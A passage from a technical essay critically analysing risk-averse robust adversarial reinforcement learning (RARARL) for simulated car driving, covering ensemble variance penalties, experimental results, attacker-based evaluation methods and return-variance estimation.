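$$\text{one entry per batch:} \quad 10\left(1 - e^{-0.03}\right) \approx 0.3$$

If the pseudocode were correct as written, about three quarters of updates would change no head. Pan and colleagues also report sampling five models for each update, which fits the description in the text far better than it fits the pseudocode.

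Under that description, each head learns from about one transition per update, compared with 32 for an ordinary DQN. Learning is slow, but the heads train on different data even though the masks aren't stored. Once the adversary is active, a protagonist transition stays in a full buffer for about 110,000 steps. The algorithm draws it about nine times in that period, and a given head has only a 23% chance of ever learning from it. The adversary has a tenth as many transitions and the algorithm draws each about ten times as often, so a given head learns from most of them. The masks therefore do less to make the adversary's heads differ.

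### The two rules

During training, the protagonist and the adversary rank their actions by

$$\hat Q_P(s,a) = Q_P(s,a) - \lambda_P \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_P^k(s,a)]$$

$$\hat Q_A(s,a) = Q_A(s,a) + \lambda_A \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_A^k(s,a)]$$

Pan and colleagues set both risk weights to 0.1.

Suppose the protagonist has five heads and is choosing between two moves at a bend:

| Move | Q-values of the five heads | Mean | Variance |
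|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the middle | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| Cut the corner | 2.5, 0.1, 2.0, 0.0, 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.004 |

If $Q_P$ is the mean of the heads, the scores are $1.0 - 0.004\lambda$ for keeping to the middle and $1.2 - 1.004\lambda$ for cutting the corner. They are equal at $\lambda = 0.2$, so the car cuts the corner when the risk weight is below 0.2 and keeps to the middle when it is above. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the scores are about 1.00 and 1.10, so the car cuts the corner despite the penalty.

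The same numbers could also be an adversary's estimates for two pushes, where a higher value means more damage. The adversary would prefer the disputed push even without a bonus for variance, because its mean is higher. With $\lambda_A = 0.1$, it would still prefer that push if the mean fell to just above 0.9, and with $\lambda_A = 1$, if the mean fell to just above 0. In their 2018 extended abstract, Pan and Canny used a risk weight of 1 for the adversary and 0.1 for the protagonist.

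### When one head drives

These calculations use the mean, but in training Pan and colleagues follow Bootstrapped DQN and use one randomly chosen head to select actions for the whole episode. That head's Q-value replaces $Q_P$, while the variance still comes from all the heads. For the five heads, the Q-value of cutting the corner minus that of keeping to the middle is 1.5, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9 and 0.4. The penalty reduces each difference by $\lambda$, which gives the following choices.

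| Risk weight | Choice by the mean | Share of episodes in which the driving head cuts the corner |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | cut the corner | 60% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | keep to the middle | 60% |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | keep to the middle | 40% |
| 0.9 to 1.5 | keep to the middle | 20% |
| above 1.5 | keep to the middle | 0% |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty changes no head's choice, so the car behaves as it would without the penalty. The choice based on the mean switches at $\lambda = 0.2$, while the choices based on individual heads switch at values from 0.4 to 1.5.

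Using one randomly chosen head to select actions in RARARL also works against the variance penalty, because it leads the protagonist to try moves on which the heads disagree, and the penalty discourages those moves. If all five estimates for cutting the corner were 0.5 lower, their mean would be 0.7. Staying in the middle would then have the higher mean even without a penalty, but two of the five heads would still rate the corner higher, even with a risk weight of 0.1. The car would therefore cut the corner in 40% of episodes. Osband and colleagues intended this kind of exploration, since an agent learns most from actions whose value is uncertain.

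### What λ is measured in

Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the mean by $c$ and the variance by $c^2$, so the car stops choosing the action with the higher mean at a risk weight $\lambda$ of $0.2/c$ instead of 0.2. With rewards ten times as large, that weight is 0.02, and the car in the example would keep to the middle at Pan and colleagues' setting of 0.1. Rescaling the rewards would thus change how the car drives unless engineers also divided $\lambda$ by $c$.

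In the racing experiment, a crash lowers the reward by 2.5. Suppose half the heads predict an immediate crash, the other half predict none, and their estimates are otherwise the same. The mean is then 1.25 lower than for an action where no head predicts a crash. The variance is $1.25^2 \approx 1.56$, so the penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.16, only an eighth of the drop in the mean. If a crash instead lowered the reward by 100, with all other rewards scaled to match, the mean would fall by 50 and the penalty would be 250.

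A multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem, because the standard deviation has the same unit as the reward. In the example, a weight of about 0.21 would reverse the choice made by the mean, whatever the unit. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) uses such a rule in *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. In its maze tasks it subtracts four or eight standard deviations, which is far more cautious than any setting discussed so far. A weight that works for one task may still not suit another. *UNIQ* (2026), another offline method, normalises the disagreement before using it because its typical size depends on the task.

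### Where the penalty acts

The algorithm uses the modified values $\hat Q$ only when an agent chooses its action during training. The multi-step learning target takes the highest plain Q-value at the agent's next decision and has no variance term. After training, Pan and colleagues select actions by the mean of the heads. They may have meant the mean to replace the single head in $\hat Q$, with the variance penalty kept, but they do not say so.

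Taken literally, the description allows the car to favour in testing the move it practised least in training. If $\lambda$ is 2 in the original example, no head ever chooses to cut the corner, so in training the car cuts it only when the exploration rule picks that move at random. With 2% random actions and nine moves, this happens once in 450 decisions. The heads get little new data about the corner, so they continue to disagree about it. In testing there is no penalty for disagreement, so the car compares only the means, 1.2 for cutting the corner and 1.0 for the alternative, and cuts the corner every time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the effect is much weaker but in the same direction.

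Osband and colleagues instead suggest using uncertainty after training. They propose that the spread of votes among the heads could be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous. While training in the simulator, a driving agent built on this suggestion would try actions on which the heads disagree, but it would avoid them on the road.

The protagonist's caution in training can still affect the finished driver, but only indirectly. Q-learning estimates the value of the best action from data collected by any policy. With a table of values, a fixed opponent and unlimited attempts at every action, the final Q-values would therefore be the same for any $\lambda_P$. When data is limited, a cautious driver's buffer contains more driving on stretches where the heads agree, which changes where its estimates are accurate.

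The protagonist's caution also affects the adversary. The adversary's learning target includes the rewards from the protagonist's next ten moves, so when the protagonist moves away from a corner where the value estimates disagree, pushing the car there appears less valuable to the adversary. The adversary's preference for actions on which the estimates disagree also determines which pushes the protagonist has to recover from, and the resulting penalties enter the protagonist's target. Each agent's risk weight therefore affects the other's learned values more directly than its own. Pan and colleagues call the variance term a guide to exploration, which fits its role for the adversary well.

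The adversary also trains against a different driver from the one that is tested. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained Bootstrapped DQN with ten separate networks on 55 Atari games. In most games, a single member played worse than an ordinary agent trained on the same amount of data, though a majority vote of all ten often made up the loss. Each member generates only a tenth of the data and learns mostly from games that other members played.

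To check this explanation, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical data, with one agent generating 90% of it and the other 10%. The agent that generated 10% did much worse. If RARARL behaves similarly, its adversary trains against weak individual heads and then faces the stronger average of all ten. Pan and colleagues do not report how well individual heads drive.

### Caution in the target

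To make the learned values themselves cautious, one could subtract the penalty inside the target. The car would then avoid roads that lead to disputed decisions as well as the disputed moves themselves. But penalties in a target accumulate. If the penalty is 0.1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the Q-value falls by

$$0.1 \times \left(0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots\right) = 0.1 \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} = 9.9$$

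This is about four times the cost of a crash, for a disagreement that would barely affect a single choice.

Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) measured such an effect in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*. Their agent controls a simulated bus line by deciding how long each bus waits at a stop, and ten networks estimate the Q-values. One version used the lowest of the ten estimates in the learning target, a common form of caution, and the other used their mean. The predicted values ended about 673 below the actual returns with the lowest estimate and about 16 above them with the mean, which also produced higher returns in all three training runs. Three runs on one simulator are a small test, but the two versions differed only in the target. RARARL avoids this danger by keeping variance out of the target, but as a result the values the protagonist learns don't include the variance penalty.

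### Do equal risk weights make the game zero-sum?

Pan and colleagues write that the interaction becomes a zero-sum game when $\lambda_A = \lambda_P$. In terms of rewards, the game is zero-sum whatever the risk weights, because the adversary always receives $-r$. That was equally true of the 2018 version with its weights of 0.1 and 1. The claim about equal weights must therefore concern the modified values, whose sum is

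$$\hat Q_P + \hat Q_A = (Q_P + Q_A) + \lambda\left(\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_A^k] - \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_P^k]\right)$$

This is zero if the adversary's heads are the protagonist's heads with the sign reversed, because reversing the sign of every estimate leaves the variance unchanged, and the penalty for one player would equal the bonus for the other. The claim would be correct if both players used a single ensemble. The protagonist would then maximize $Q - \lambda \mathrm{Var}$ and the adversary would minimize it.

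RARARL has two ensembles with separate networks and separate replay buffers. Suppose both agents estimate the value of a situation correctly, at 1.2 for the protagonist and −1.2 for the adversary. The protagonist's heads have a variance of 0.04, while those of the less experienced adversary have a variance of 1. With both risk weights at 0.1, the modified values are

$$\hat Q_P = 1.2 - 0.004 = 1.196, \qquad \hat Q_A = -1.2 + 0.1 = -1.1$$

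They add up to 0.096. Even this comparison makes cancellation look more plausible than it is, because the two agents never choose at the same moment. The protagonist's Q-values are for its own moves in states where it has control, and the adversary's are for pushes in other states, so the variance terms usually share no state and action at which they could cancel.

The adversary's bonus for ensemble variance does not necessarily hurt the protagonist. If the adversary chooses a push whose value the ensemble members disagree about over one with higher expected damage, it gives up some of its own return, and the protagonist gains the same amount. The bonus also shrinks as the agents train, even though the car and the rewards stay the same. The minimax theory of zero-sum games applies to the expected returns, but it does not show that two agents following these rules will approach an equilibrium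 of the modified values.

### How sharing distorts disagreement

Using the variance this way assumes that it reflects how uncertain the car should be. Sharing layers between the heads makes it a less reliable measure of that uncertainty. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a shared network saves computation "at the cost of lower diversity between heads". *Improving the Diversity of Bootstrapped DQN by Replacing Priors With Noise* (2022) argues that the heads' predictions will eventually become similar or even identical.

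In four Atari games, Lin and colleagues varied the number of layers the ensemble members shared and measured how widely the members' votes were spread. More sharing made the votes more uniform, improved the individual members' play, and reduced the advantage of voting. This may be a good tradeoff when the only goal is to play well, but it makes disagreement a less informative warning for a driving agent that relies on it.

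Ghasemipour and colleagues compared several ways of building an ensemble, including one that, like RARARL, separates the heads only at the last layer. With 64 members, this shared design trained at 88% of the speed of a single network, while 64 separate networks trained at 11%. The shared design was competitive on simpler tasks, but it failed with most settings on the harder task of guiding a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, where separate networks did well. The robot had to learn from a fixed set of recordings, so it could not correct a mistaken estimate by trying the action. RARARL's protagonist can try actions in the simulator, which should make it less dependent on accurate disagreement among the ensemble's members.

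Shared targets can also suppress disagreement. Suppose the heads disagree about the value of a hairpin, and the road leading to it is familiar and deterministic. If each head has its own target, head $i$ learns $Q^i(s) = r + \gamma Q^i(s')$ one step before the hairpin, so the variance there is $\gamma^2$ times the variance at the hairpin. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, of the hairpin's variance remains ten steps before it, and the car has time to slow down. If all the heads learn from the same target and fit it exactly, their variance one step before the hairpin is zero.

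A common target that already includes a penalty can even make the agent optimistic. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this for extremely wide neural networks, in which a prediction in one place can depend negatively on a target in another. Suppose a Q-value equals one uncertain quantity minus 0.6 times a second, and the heads' estimates of these quantities vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 2. With separate targets, the agent calculates the standard deviation of the whole combination and subtracts

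$$\sqrt{1^2 + (0.6 \times 2)^2} \approx 1.56$$

With a common target, the calculation subtracts a standard deviation from each quantity before combining them. The total change is $-1 + 0.6 \times 2 = +0.2$, so the penalty becomes a bonus. Separate targets prevent this because a standard deviation is never negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues found such a bonus in 221 of 1,000 simulations with randomly generated data and simple linear models.

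The choice between shared and separate targets also mattered for full-sized networks. In the maze tasks, both methods with cautious shared targets failed completely, whether they used 4 networks or 64, while the method with separate targets beat the best earlier results. The programs differed by only two lines. Pan and colleagues write a single target function $Q_P^*$ for the protagonist and do not specify whether each head has its own. If each head does, as in Bootstrapped DQN, disagreement about the value of a hairpin can spread to the value estimates for earlier points on the road.

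Separate targets do not always improve performance. Zhang and colleagues mixed each network's own estimate with the lowest estimate in the ensemble and varied the proportions on two simulated robots. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Share of the network's own estimate in the target | Ant (a four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14,045 ± 3,087 | 4,199 ± 4,128 |
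| 25% | 8,929 ± 6,971 | 8,170 ± 1,977 |
| 50% | 5,375 ± 6,876 | 12,311 ± 3,250 |
| 75% | 4,564 ± 9,154 | 13,157 ± 2,978 |
| 100% | −11 ± 8 | 16,609 ± 5,711 |

Full independence gave the best result on HalfCheetah but failed in every run on Ant. At intermediate settings on Ant, some runs returned more than 20,000 and others almost nothing. The shared part of the target was the lowest estimate, so changing the amount of sharing also changed the amount of caution, and the sweep can't separate their effects. Zhang and colleagues also don't treat the networks' disagreement as a measurement of epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on how the ensemble is built and trained.

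## The driving experiment and its results

In a 2019 paper, Pan and colleagues tested RARARL on one simulated track, the Michigan Speedway in TORCS. The input was four colour images of the track at a time, each 84 by 84 pixels, and the car had nine possible moves. Each ensemble had ten heads, and both risk weights were 0.1. From step 550,000, the adversary took one step after every ten by the protagonist.

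### What the car earned

At each step the car received

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.025\,v\left(\cos\alpha - |\sin\alpha| - 2p/w\right) & \text{if the car is neither stuck nor damaged} \\ -2.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\alpha$ the angle between its direction of travel and the road, $p$ its distance from the centre of the road and $w$ the road's width. The second line is the catastrophe reward, and a car that is both stuck and damaged pays this penalty only once per step.

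The first line rewards speed along the road. At a speed of 20, a car driving straight down the middle earns $0.025 \times 20 = 0.5$ per step. Halfway to the edge it earns 0.25, and at the edge it earns nothing. If it is in the middle but points 10 degrees away from the road's direction, it earns 0.41. Beyond 45 degrees the reward is negative, and driving faster makes it more negative.

Pan and colleagues wanted an asymmetric reward, with small gains for good driving and a large loss for a disaster. At a speed of 20, a perfect step earns 0.5, so the crash penalty of 2.5 cancels out five perfect steps. They do not give the unit of speed, and at a speed of 100 a single perfect step would be enough to offset the penalty. If a crash ends the run, the car also loses its later rewards, which at 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99 would total about 50, far more than the penalty.

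### Six drivers and three tests

The experiment compared an ordinary DQN with five ensembles. One ensemble trained on an undisturbed track, two with random disturbances, and two against a learned adversary. In each pair, only one ensemble used the variance terms. The adversarial ensemble without them represented RARL, although its turn-taking and learning algorithm differed from RARL's.

Pan and colleagues tested all six agents on an undisturbed track, then with one random move after every ten of the driver's moves, and finally with a trained adversary choosing that extra move. The table gives the average catastrophe reward per episode, with the approximate number of crashes in brackets.

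| Training | No disturbance | Random moves | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −0.80 (0.32) | −3.0 (1.2) | −4.0 (1.6) |
| Ensemble | −0.90 (0.36) | −1.1 (0.44) | −2.5 (1.0) |
| Ensemble, random disturbances | −0.10 (0.04) | −1.0 (0.40) | −2.1 (0.84) |
| The same with variance penalty | −0.09 (0.04) | −0.4 (0.16) | −2.0 (0.80) |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 (0.12) | −0.5 (0.20) | −1.0 (0.40) |
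| The same with variance terms (RARARL) | −0.08 (0.03) | −0.1 (0.04) | −0.1 (0.04) |

The numbers in brackets are the rewards divided by −2.5. Treating them as crash counts assumes that each crash is penalised for exactly one step and that the car never gets stuck without crashing. Neither assumption is safe. A car that stays against the wall for ten steps after a crash could be penalised ten times and so be counted as ten crashes. The averages of −3.0 and −4.0 show that some episodes did contain more than one penalised step. The bracketed numbers are therefore better read as upper limits on the number of crashes behind each average.

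### Separating the effects

The ensemble made a large difference even without an adversary or variance penalty in training. Compared with the ordinary DQN, it reduced crashes per episode from about 1.2 to 0.44 under random moves and from 1.6 to 1.0 under the adversary, but it did no better on the undisturbed track.

Training with random disturbances improved the catastrophe reward only from −1.1 to −1.0 in the test with random moves, even though the agent had practised on this kind of disturbance. It helped much more on the undisturbed track, perhaps because the car had learned to recover from its own mistakes. Replacing the random disturbances with a learned adversary halved the losses in both disturbed tests. Without the variance terms, however, the adversarially trained car did worse on the undisturbed track than the randomly trained one, scoring −0.30 compared with −0.10.

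The effect of the variance terms under adversarial attack depends heavily on how the car trained:

| Tested against the adversary | Without variance terms | With variance terms | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with random disturbances | −2.1 | −2.0 | 0.1 |
| Trained against an adversary | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Under attack, the risk term reduced crashes by about 0.04 per episode for the randomly trained car and 0.36 for the adversarially trained one. Pan and colleagues say the term improved robustness under both random and adversarial perturbations, which is technically true, but the improvement for the randomly trained car under attack was tiny. That car benefited more in the test with random moves, where its catastrophe reward went from −1.0 to −0.4.

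The two rows also compare different changes. With random disturbances, only the protagonist has a variance term. In the adversarial pair, the protagonist gains a penalty and the adversary gains a bonus, so the improvement of 0.9 could come from either or from the combination. The penalty had only a small effect in the random pair, which hints that the adversary's bonus caused most of the improvement. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues would have needed two more agents, one with only the protagonist's penalty and one with only the adversary's bonus.

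### Which adversary did the testing?

The 0.9 may also be partly due to the RARARL protagonist's familiarity with its opponent. Pan and colleagues write only that they tested with "a trained adversarial agent". Four of the six drivers had never had a learned adversary, so at least those four must have faced one trained against some other driver. If all six faced the adversary from the RARARL run, the RARARL protagonist was the only driver that had trained against its test opponent.

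The results fit this suspicion but don't prove it. RARARL scored −0.1 against both the adversary and random moves, so the adversary did the driver no more measurable harm than random moves did. The driver may have been that robust, or the adversary may have stopped finding weaknesses in the driver it trained with, in which case a new adversary might still find some.

The 2018 extended abstract suggests the same. In it, Pan and colleagues describe testing all models with "our trained adversarial agent", on the same track and with the same six kinds of driver. They report significantly fewer catastrophes after adversarial training but present the results only as curves. They set the adversary's risk weight to 1 there instead of 0.1, so a second table of results could have given some idea of how much the adversary's bonus matters.

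### How much weight the table can bear

Pan and colleagues do not report the number of training runs, the number of test episodes or confidence intervals. Deep reinforcement learning can produce very different policies from different random seeds, which is why Pinto and colleagues had trained 50 policies per task two years earlier. The gap between −4.0 and −0.1 is large and may well reappear if the experiment is repeated. The gap between −0.10 and −0.08 on the undisturbed track amounts to one penalised step in 125 episodes, which is too small to support any conclusion.

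The table's title calls the figures averages of the "best" catastrophe reward, but Pan and colleagues don't explain the word "best". They tested the agents repeatedly during training, so it may mean the best point on each curve. Picking the best of many noisy measurements makes a driver look safer than it is. Suppose a driver averages 0.4 penalised steps per episode, a catastrophe reward of −1.0, and does not improve. If researchers test it at 20 points in training, for ten episodes each, it averages 4 penalised steps per test. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the lowest of the 20 will be 0.84 on average, which would appear in the table as −0.21. This selection would improve every agent's figure, but not equally, so the order of the agents could change.

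The experiment used a single racetrack in one simulator, with one schedule and one kind of disturbance, and the paper mentions no traffic. Pan and colleagues named surgical robotics as a field for future work.

### Freezing the driver and training a new attacker

A stricter test prevents familiarity with the adversary from affecting the results. Researchers freeze each trained protagonist, train a new adversary specifically to beat it, and measure the protagonist's return against that adversary. Pinto and colleagues had already used this approach with RARL in 2017.

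For a frozen policy $\mu$, the quantity of interest is its return against the worst possible adversary. A trained adversary $\hat\nu$ can only approximate this:

$$V^{\mu,\hat\nu}(s) \ge \min_\nu V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$$

A low return therefore proves that the driver has a weakness, while a high return may only mean that the attacker learned badly.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the test in *UACER* to compare earlier methods with theirs, which has an ensemble of Q-networks for each player. They trained every method with five seeds on four simulated control tasks, then trained an adversary against each frozen protagonist. The table shows the mean return and its spread for three of the methods.

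| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 |
| Walker | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 |
| Cheetah | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 |

UACER has the highest mean on every task, though its lead over QARL on Cheetah is smaller than the spread. On the pole task, the spread is larger than the mean, which implies that some runs did well while others earned almost nothing, so the number of seeds matters. Wu and colleagues label the spread a standard error, but it is probably a standard deviation, because the standard error of five non-negative returns cannot exceed their mean. They left out the ordinary agent trained without an adversary on the grounds that it has no adversarial component. They could still have tested it, since an adversary can train against any frozen policy, and the comparison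 would have shown how much adversarial training helped.

Testing an agent against one newly trained attacker may not be enough, because a learned attacker depends on settings such as its learning rate. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, a study of attacks on observations, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six kinds of agent. The strongest 5% of combinations overlapped little between kinds of agent, so an attacker tuned to beat one agent may be weak against another and make that agent look more robust than it is.

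Their full evaluation tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers of three types, whereas earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200 attackers. The type of attacker also mattered a great deal. On a simulated walker, an agent trained with PA-ATLA scored 5,781 without attack, 4,701 against the strongest attacker of one type, and 1,624 against the strongest of another.

Averaging over attackers can hide such failures, because an agent may cope with most attackers and fail badly against a few. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the lowest return, or the CVaR across attackers, which here means the average return against the most damaging few per cent. Testing six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, but for one attacker type, a random sample of 56 settings found attacks nearly as strong as the strongest from the full search. The reported results make the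 methods look somewhat better than they are, because each method's final training settings were chosen using the same set of attackers as the reported test.

The strength of the disturbance also needs to vary. Schott and colleagues found that agents trained at one constant attack strength were robust at about that strength, but the benefit did not carry over well to much weaker or stronger attacks. For the racing car, this would mean testing with hostile moves both more and less frequent than one in eleven.

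### An adversary that chooses its moment

A more recent driving experiment lets the adversary choose when to attack. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a car to make a left turn across traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The car controls only its acceleration. It receives 26 numbers describing its own motion and the positions and speeds of up to six nearby vehicles, rather than a camera image. The adversary alters these numbers and, unlike RARARL's adversary, does not interfere with the controls.

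A run lasts at most 30 steps, and the adversary may attack in at most five of them. At each step, the adversary receives the true state, the acceleration the car is about to choose and the number of attacks left. It then chooses whether to attack and a target acceleration for the car. A separate calculation searches for a small change in the 26 numbers that would make the car choose that target.

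The game is *general-sum*, meaning that one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. The car's reward is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for a collision. Wei and colleagues give the adversary 1 for a collision and nothing otherwise, so that it gains nothing by just slowing the car down. In a zero-sum version, the adversary could gain 1.5, more than the collision penalty, by halving the car's speed from the maximum for three steps, without endangering anyone.

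Because attacks are rare, ordinary training batches would contain few of them. The method, called CARRL, stores attacked and normal steps in separate buffers and draws half of every batch from each buffer. It also penalises the car's policy for responding too differently to the doctored numbers than to the true ones.

The next table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. The attack strength is the most the adversary can change each number. PPO is a standard learning method, SAC-Lag adds a safety constraint to another standard method, and DARRL trains under continuous attacks.

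| Driver | No attack | Strength 0.03 | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.07 | Mean speed, no attack (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 12.97 |
| SAC-Lag | 3.7 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 12.68 |
| DARRL | 18.3 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 0.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 | 10.98 |

PPO drove perfectly without attacks but crashed in more than four out of five runs under attack. CARRL's collision rate stayed below 5% at the two lower attack strengths and rose sharply at the highest. Wei and colleagues report that CARRL reduces the collision rate by at least 22.66%, but this figure is the difference in percentage points between CARRL and SAC-Lag at strength 0.07, where the relative reduction is 37%. CARRL also drove about 15% more slowly than PPO without attacks. There is no comparison at equal speed, so it is unclear how much of CARRL's safety comes from driving more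 slowly.

These tests are easier to interpret than the 2019 ones because Wei and colleagues report collisions directly and give the spread across seeds. But the figures don't match the stated design of five seeds with 500 test episodes each. Success rates averaged over 2,500 episodes would be multiples of 0.04 percentage points, and CARRL's 96.33% at strength 0.03 is not. Nearly all the printed rates are multiples of one sixth of a percentage point, which three seeds with 200 episodes each would produce. Wei and colleagues also don't say whether they trained a new attacker for each driver. If they reused the one from CARRL's training, the comparison has the same weakness suspected in the RARARL experiment.

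They did try a different attack, removing the limit of five so that the adversary could strike at every step. Compared with a version of CARRL trained under these continuous attacks, the original had 26.83 percentage points fewer collisions, but its success rate was 6.5 points lower. Runs that ended in neither a collision nor a success must therefore have been about 33 points more common. In those runs, the car presumably stayed out of the junction until time ran out.

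## State spaces and convergence guarantees

No theorem shows that RARARL's training converges or that it produces a good driving policy. One method for estimating return variance does have convergence proofs. Pan and colleagues rejected it because it "assumes that the number of states is limited", whereas real driving could involve infinitely many, but this objection is only partly right.

### Learning return variance from single steps

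The method comes from Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2016), in *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go*. It takes a fixed policy and estimates two quantities for each state: the expected return $V(s)$ and the expected square of the return, $M(s)$, known as the second moment. The return variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s] = M(s) - V(s)^2$$

The second moment obeys a recursion much like the one for the expected return. If $r$ is the reward in state $s$ and $G'$ is the return from the next state on, then $G = r + \gamma G'$, and squaring both sides gives

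$$G^2 = r^2 + 2\gamma r\,G' + \gamma^2 G'^2$$

Taking expectations over the next state $s'$ and everything after it yields

$$M(s) = r^2 + 2\gamma r\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[M(s')]$$

Suppose the car earns 1 now, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and then reaches one of two roads with equal probability. The first road returns exactly 10, so its second moment is 100. The second returns 0 or 20 with equal probability, so its expected return is also 10 but its second moment is 200. The expected return from the start is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. The second moment is

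$$1 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 10 + 0.81 \times 150 = 140.5$$

and the variance is $140.5 - 100 = 40.5$.

A car that doesn't know these probabilities can learn both quantities from the same transitions. After each step it makes two corrections:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

$$M(s) \leftarrow M(s) + \alpha\left[r^2 + 2\gamma r V(s') + \gamma^2 M(s') - M(s)\right]$$

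The second correction uses the current estimate of $V$, which is wrong at first. But the corrections to $V$ never depend on $M$, so $V$ converges by itself, and $M$ converges as the error in $V$ shrinks. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) uses this one-way dependence to bound the errors in the estimated mean and variance throughout learning.

Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative result if the errors in $M$ and $V$ don't match. Tamar and colleagues show this on a chain of 30 states in which every step gives a reward of $-1$ and the agent moves towards the end with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3. When they fitted a straight line to $V$ and a parabola to $M$, the estimated variance was negative in the last two states. They fix this by adding constraints to the fit. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return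 Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) avoids the subtraction by treating the squared prediction error as a reward and learning its discounted sum, with $\gamma^2$ as the discount factor. If these estimates are stored in a table and start at zero, they can't become negative.

### Is the number of states limited?

Tamar and colleagues do assume a finite set of states in their proofs. But they don't keep a separate entry for each one. They describe a state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and estimate both quantities as weighted sums,

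$$V(s) \approx w_V \cdot \phi(s), \qquad M(s) \approx w_M \cdot \phi(s)$$

so the algorithm learns only as many weights as there are features. (The two sums may also use different features.) They present this as the first approximation scheme for return variance in large state spaces. An earlier version of the work, *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2013), tested it on a maze with a continuous, four-dimensional state. The objection therefore describes the formal setting of the theorems accurately but misses the purpose of the method.

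Requiring a finite set of states isn't much of an obstacle for a simulated car either. RARARL's four camera images contain 84,672 numbers in total. If each number has the usual 256 levels, there are 256^84,672 possible inputs, which is a huge but finite number.

More seriously, the proofs require the policy and the features in the weighted sums to be fixed. Even then, the algorithm converges to the best self-consistent fit those features allow, which may be poor. During RARARL's training, both policies and the features keep changing, so the theorem doesn't apply.

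The guarantee could apply after training. Each of RARARL's heads is already a weighted sum of 512 features. Engineers could freeze the driver, the adversary and the shared layers, remove any redundant features, and learn one set of weights for $V$ and another for $M$. This would estimate how much the trained driver's return varies, which the ensemble does not measure.

Pan and colleagues' neural ensembles learn their own features from camera images and can rank actions while the policies change, but the method loses the convergence guarantee. It also replaces return variance with ensemble variance, although their stated objection to return variance concerned only how to estimate it.

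### A utility function inside Q-learning

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021) tried to recover some guarantees. They returned to tables of Q-values and added a second source of caution, which Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) had developed in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* to model how people make decisions.

Ordinary Q-learning moves an entry in proportion to the prediction error

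$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)$$

Shen and colleagues pass this error through a utility function first. With the exponential function that Gao and colleagues chose, the rule is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[1 - e^{-b\delta}\right]$$

where $b > 0$ sets the degree of risk aversion. Bad surprises then count for more than good ones. With $b = 0.5$, an error of +2 raises the entry by $0.63\alpha$, while an error of −2 lowers it by $1.72\alpha$. The entry stops drifting when the average correction is zero, at

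$$Q(s,a) = -\frac1b \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-b\left(r + \gamma \max_c Q(s',c)\right)}\right]$$

This is the entropic risk measure of the next reward plus the discounted future. For the gamble that pays 0 or 2, with $b = 1$, the entry settles at 0.566 however often the agent plays.

Shen and colleagues prove convergence for finite sets of states and actions. Their proof requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state, that the learning rate shrink at a suitable pace, and that the slope of the utility function stay between two positive constants. The exponential function violates the last condition because its slope is nearly zero for large gains and very large for large losses.

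This matters in practice. Suppose an entry stands at 11, with $\alpha = b = 0.1$, and a crash produces an error of −100. The correction is

$$0.1 \times (1 - e^{10}) \approx -2{,}203$$

A better-than-expected outcome can raise the entry by at most 0.1, so the entry would need about 22,000 visits without a bad surprise to recover. Gao and colleagues propose truncating the exponential function at extreme values, and *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the convergence proof to utilities of this kind.

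### The whole return or one step at a time

Gao and colleagues write that this rule finds the policy with the highest expected utility of the total discounted return. (Their formula also omits the logarithm, so its expansion would penalise the second moment instead of the variance.) The rule's limit is different. Since each entry is the risk measure of a reward plus other entries, the risk measure ends up nested inside itself. With $\rho_b$ for the entropic risk measure, a policy's value is

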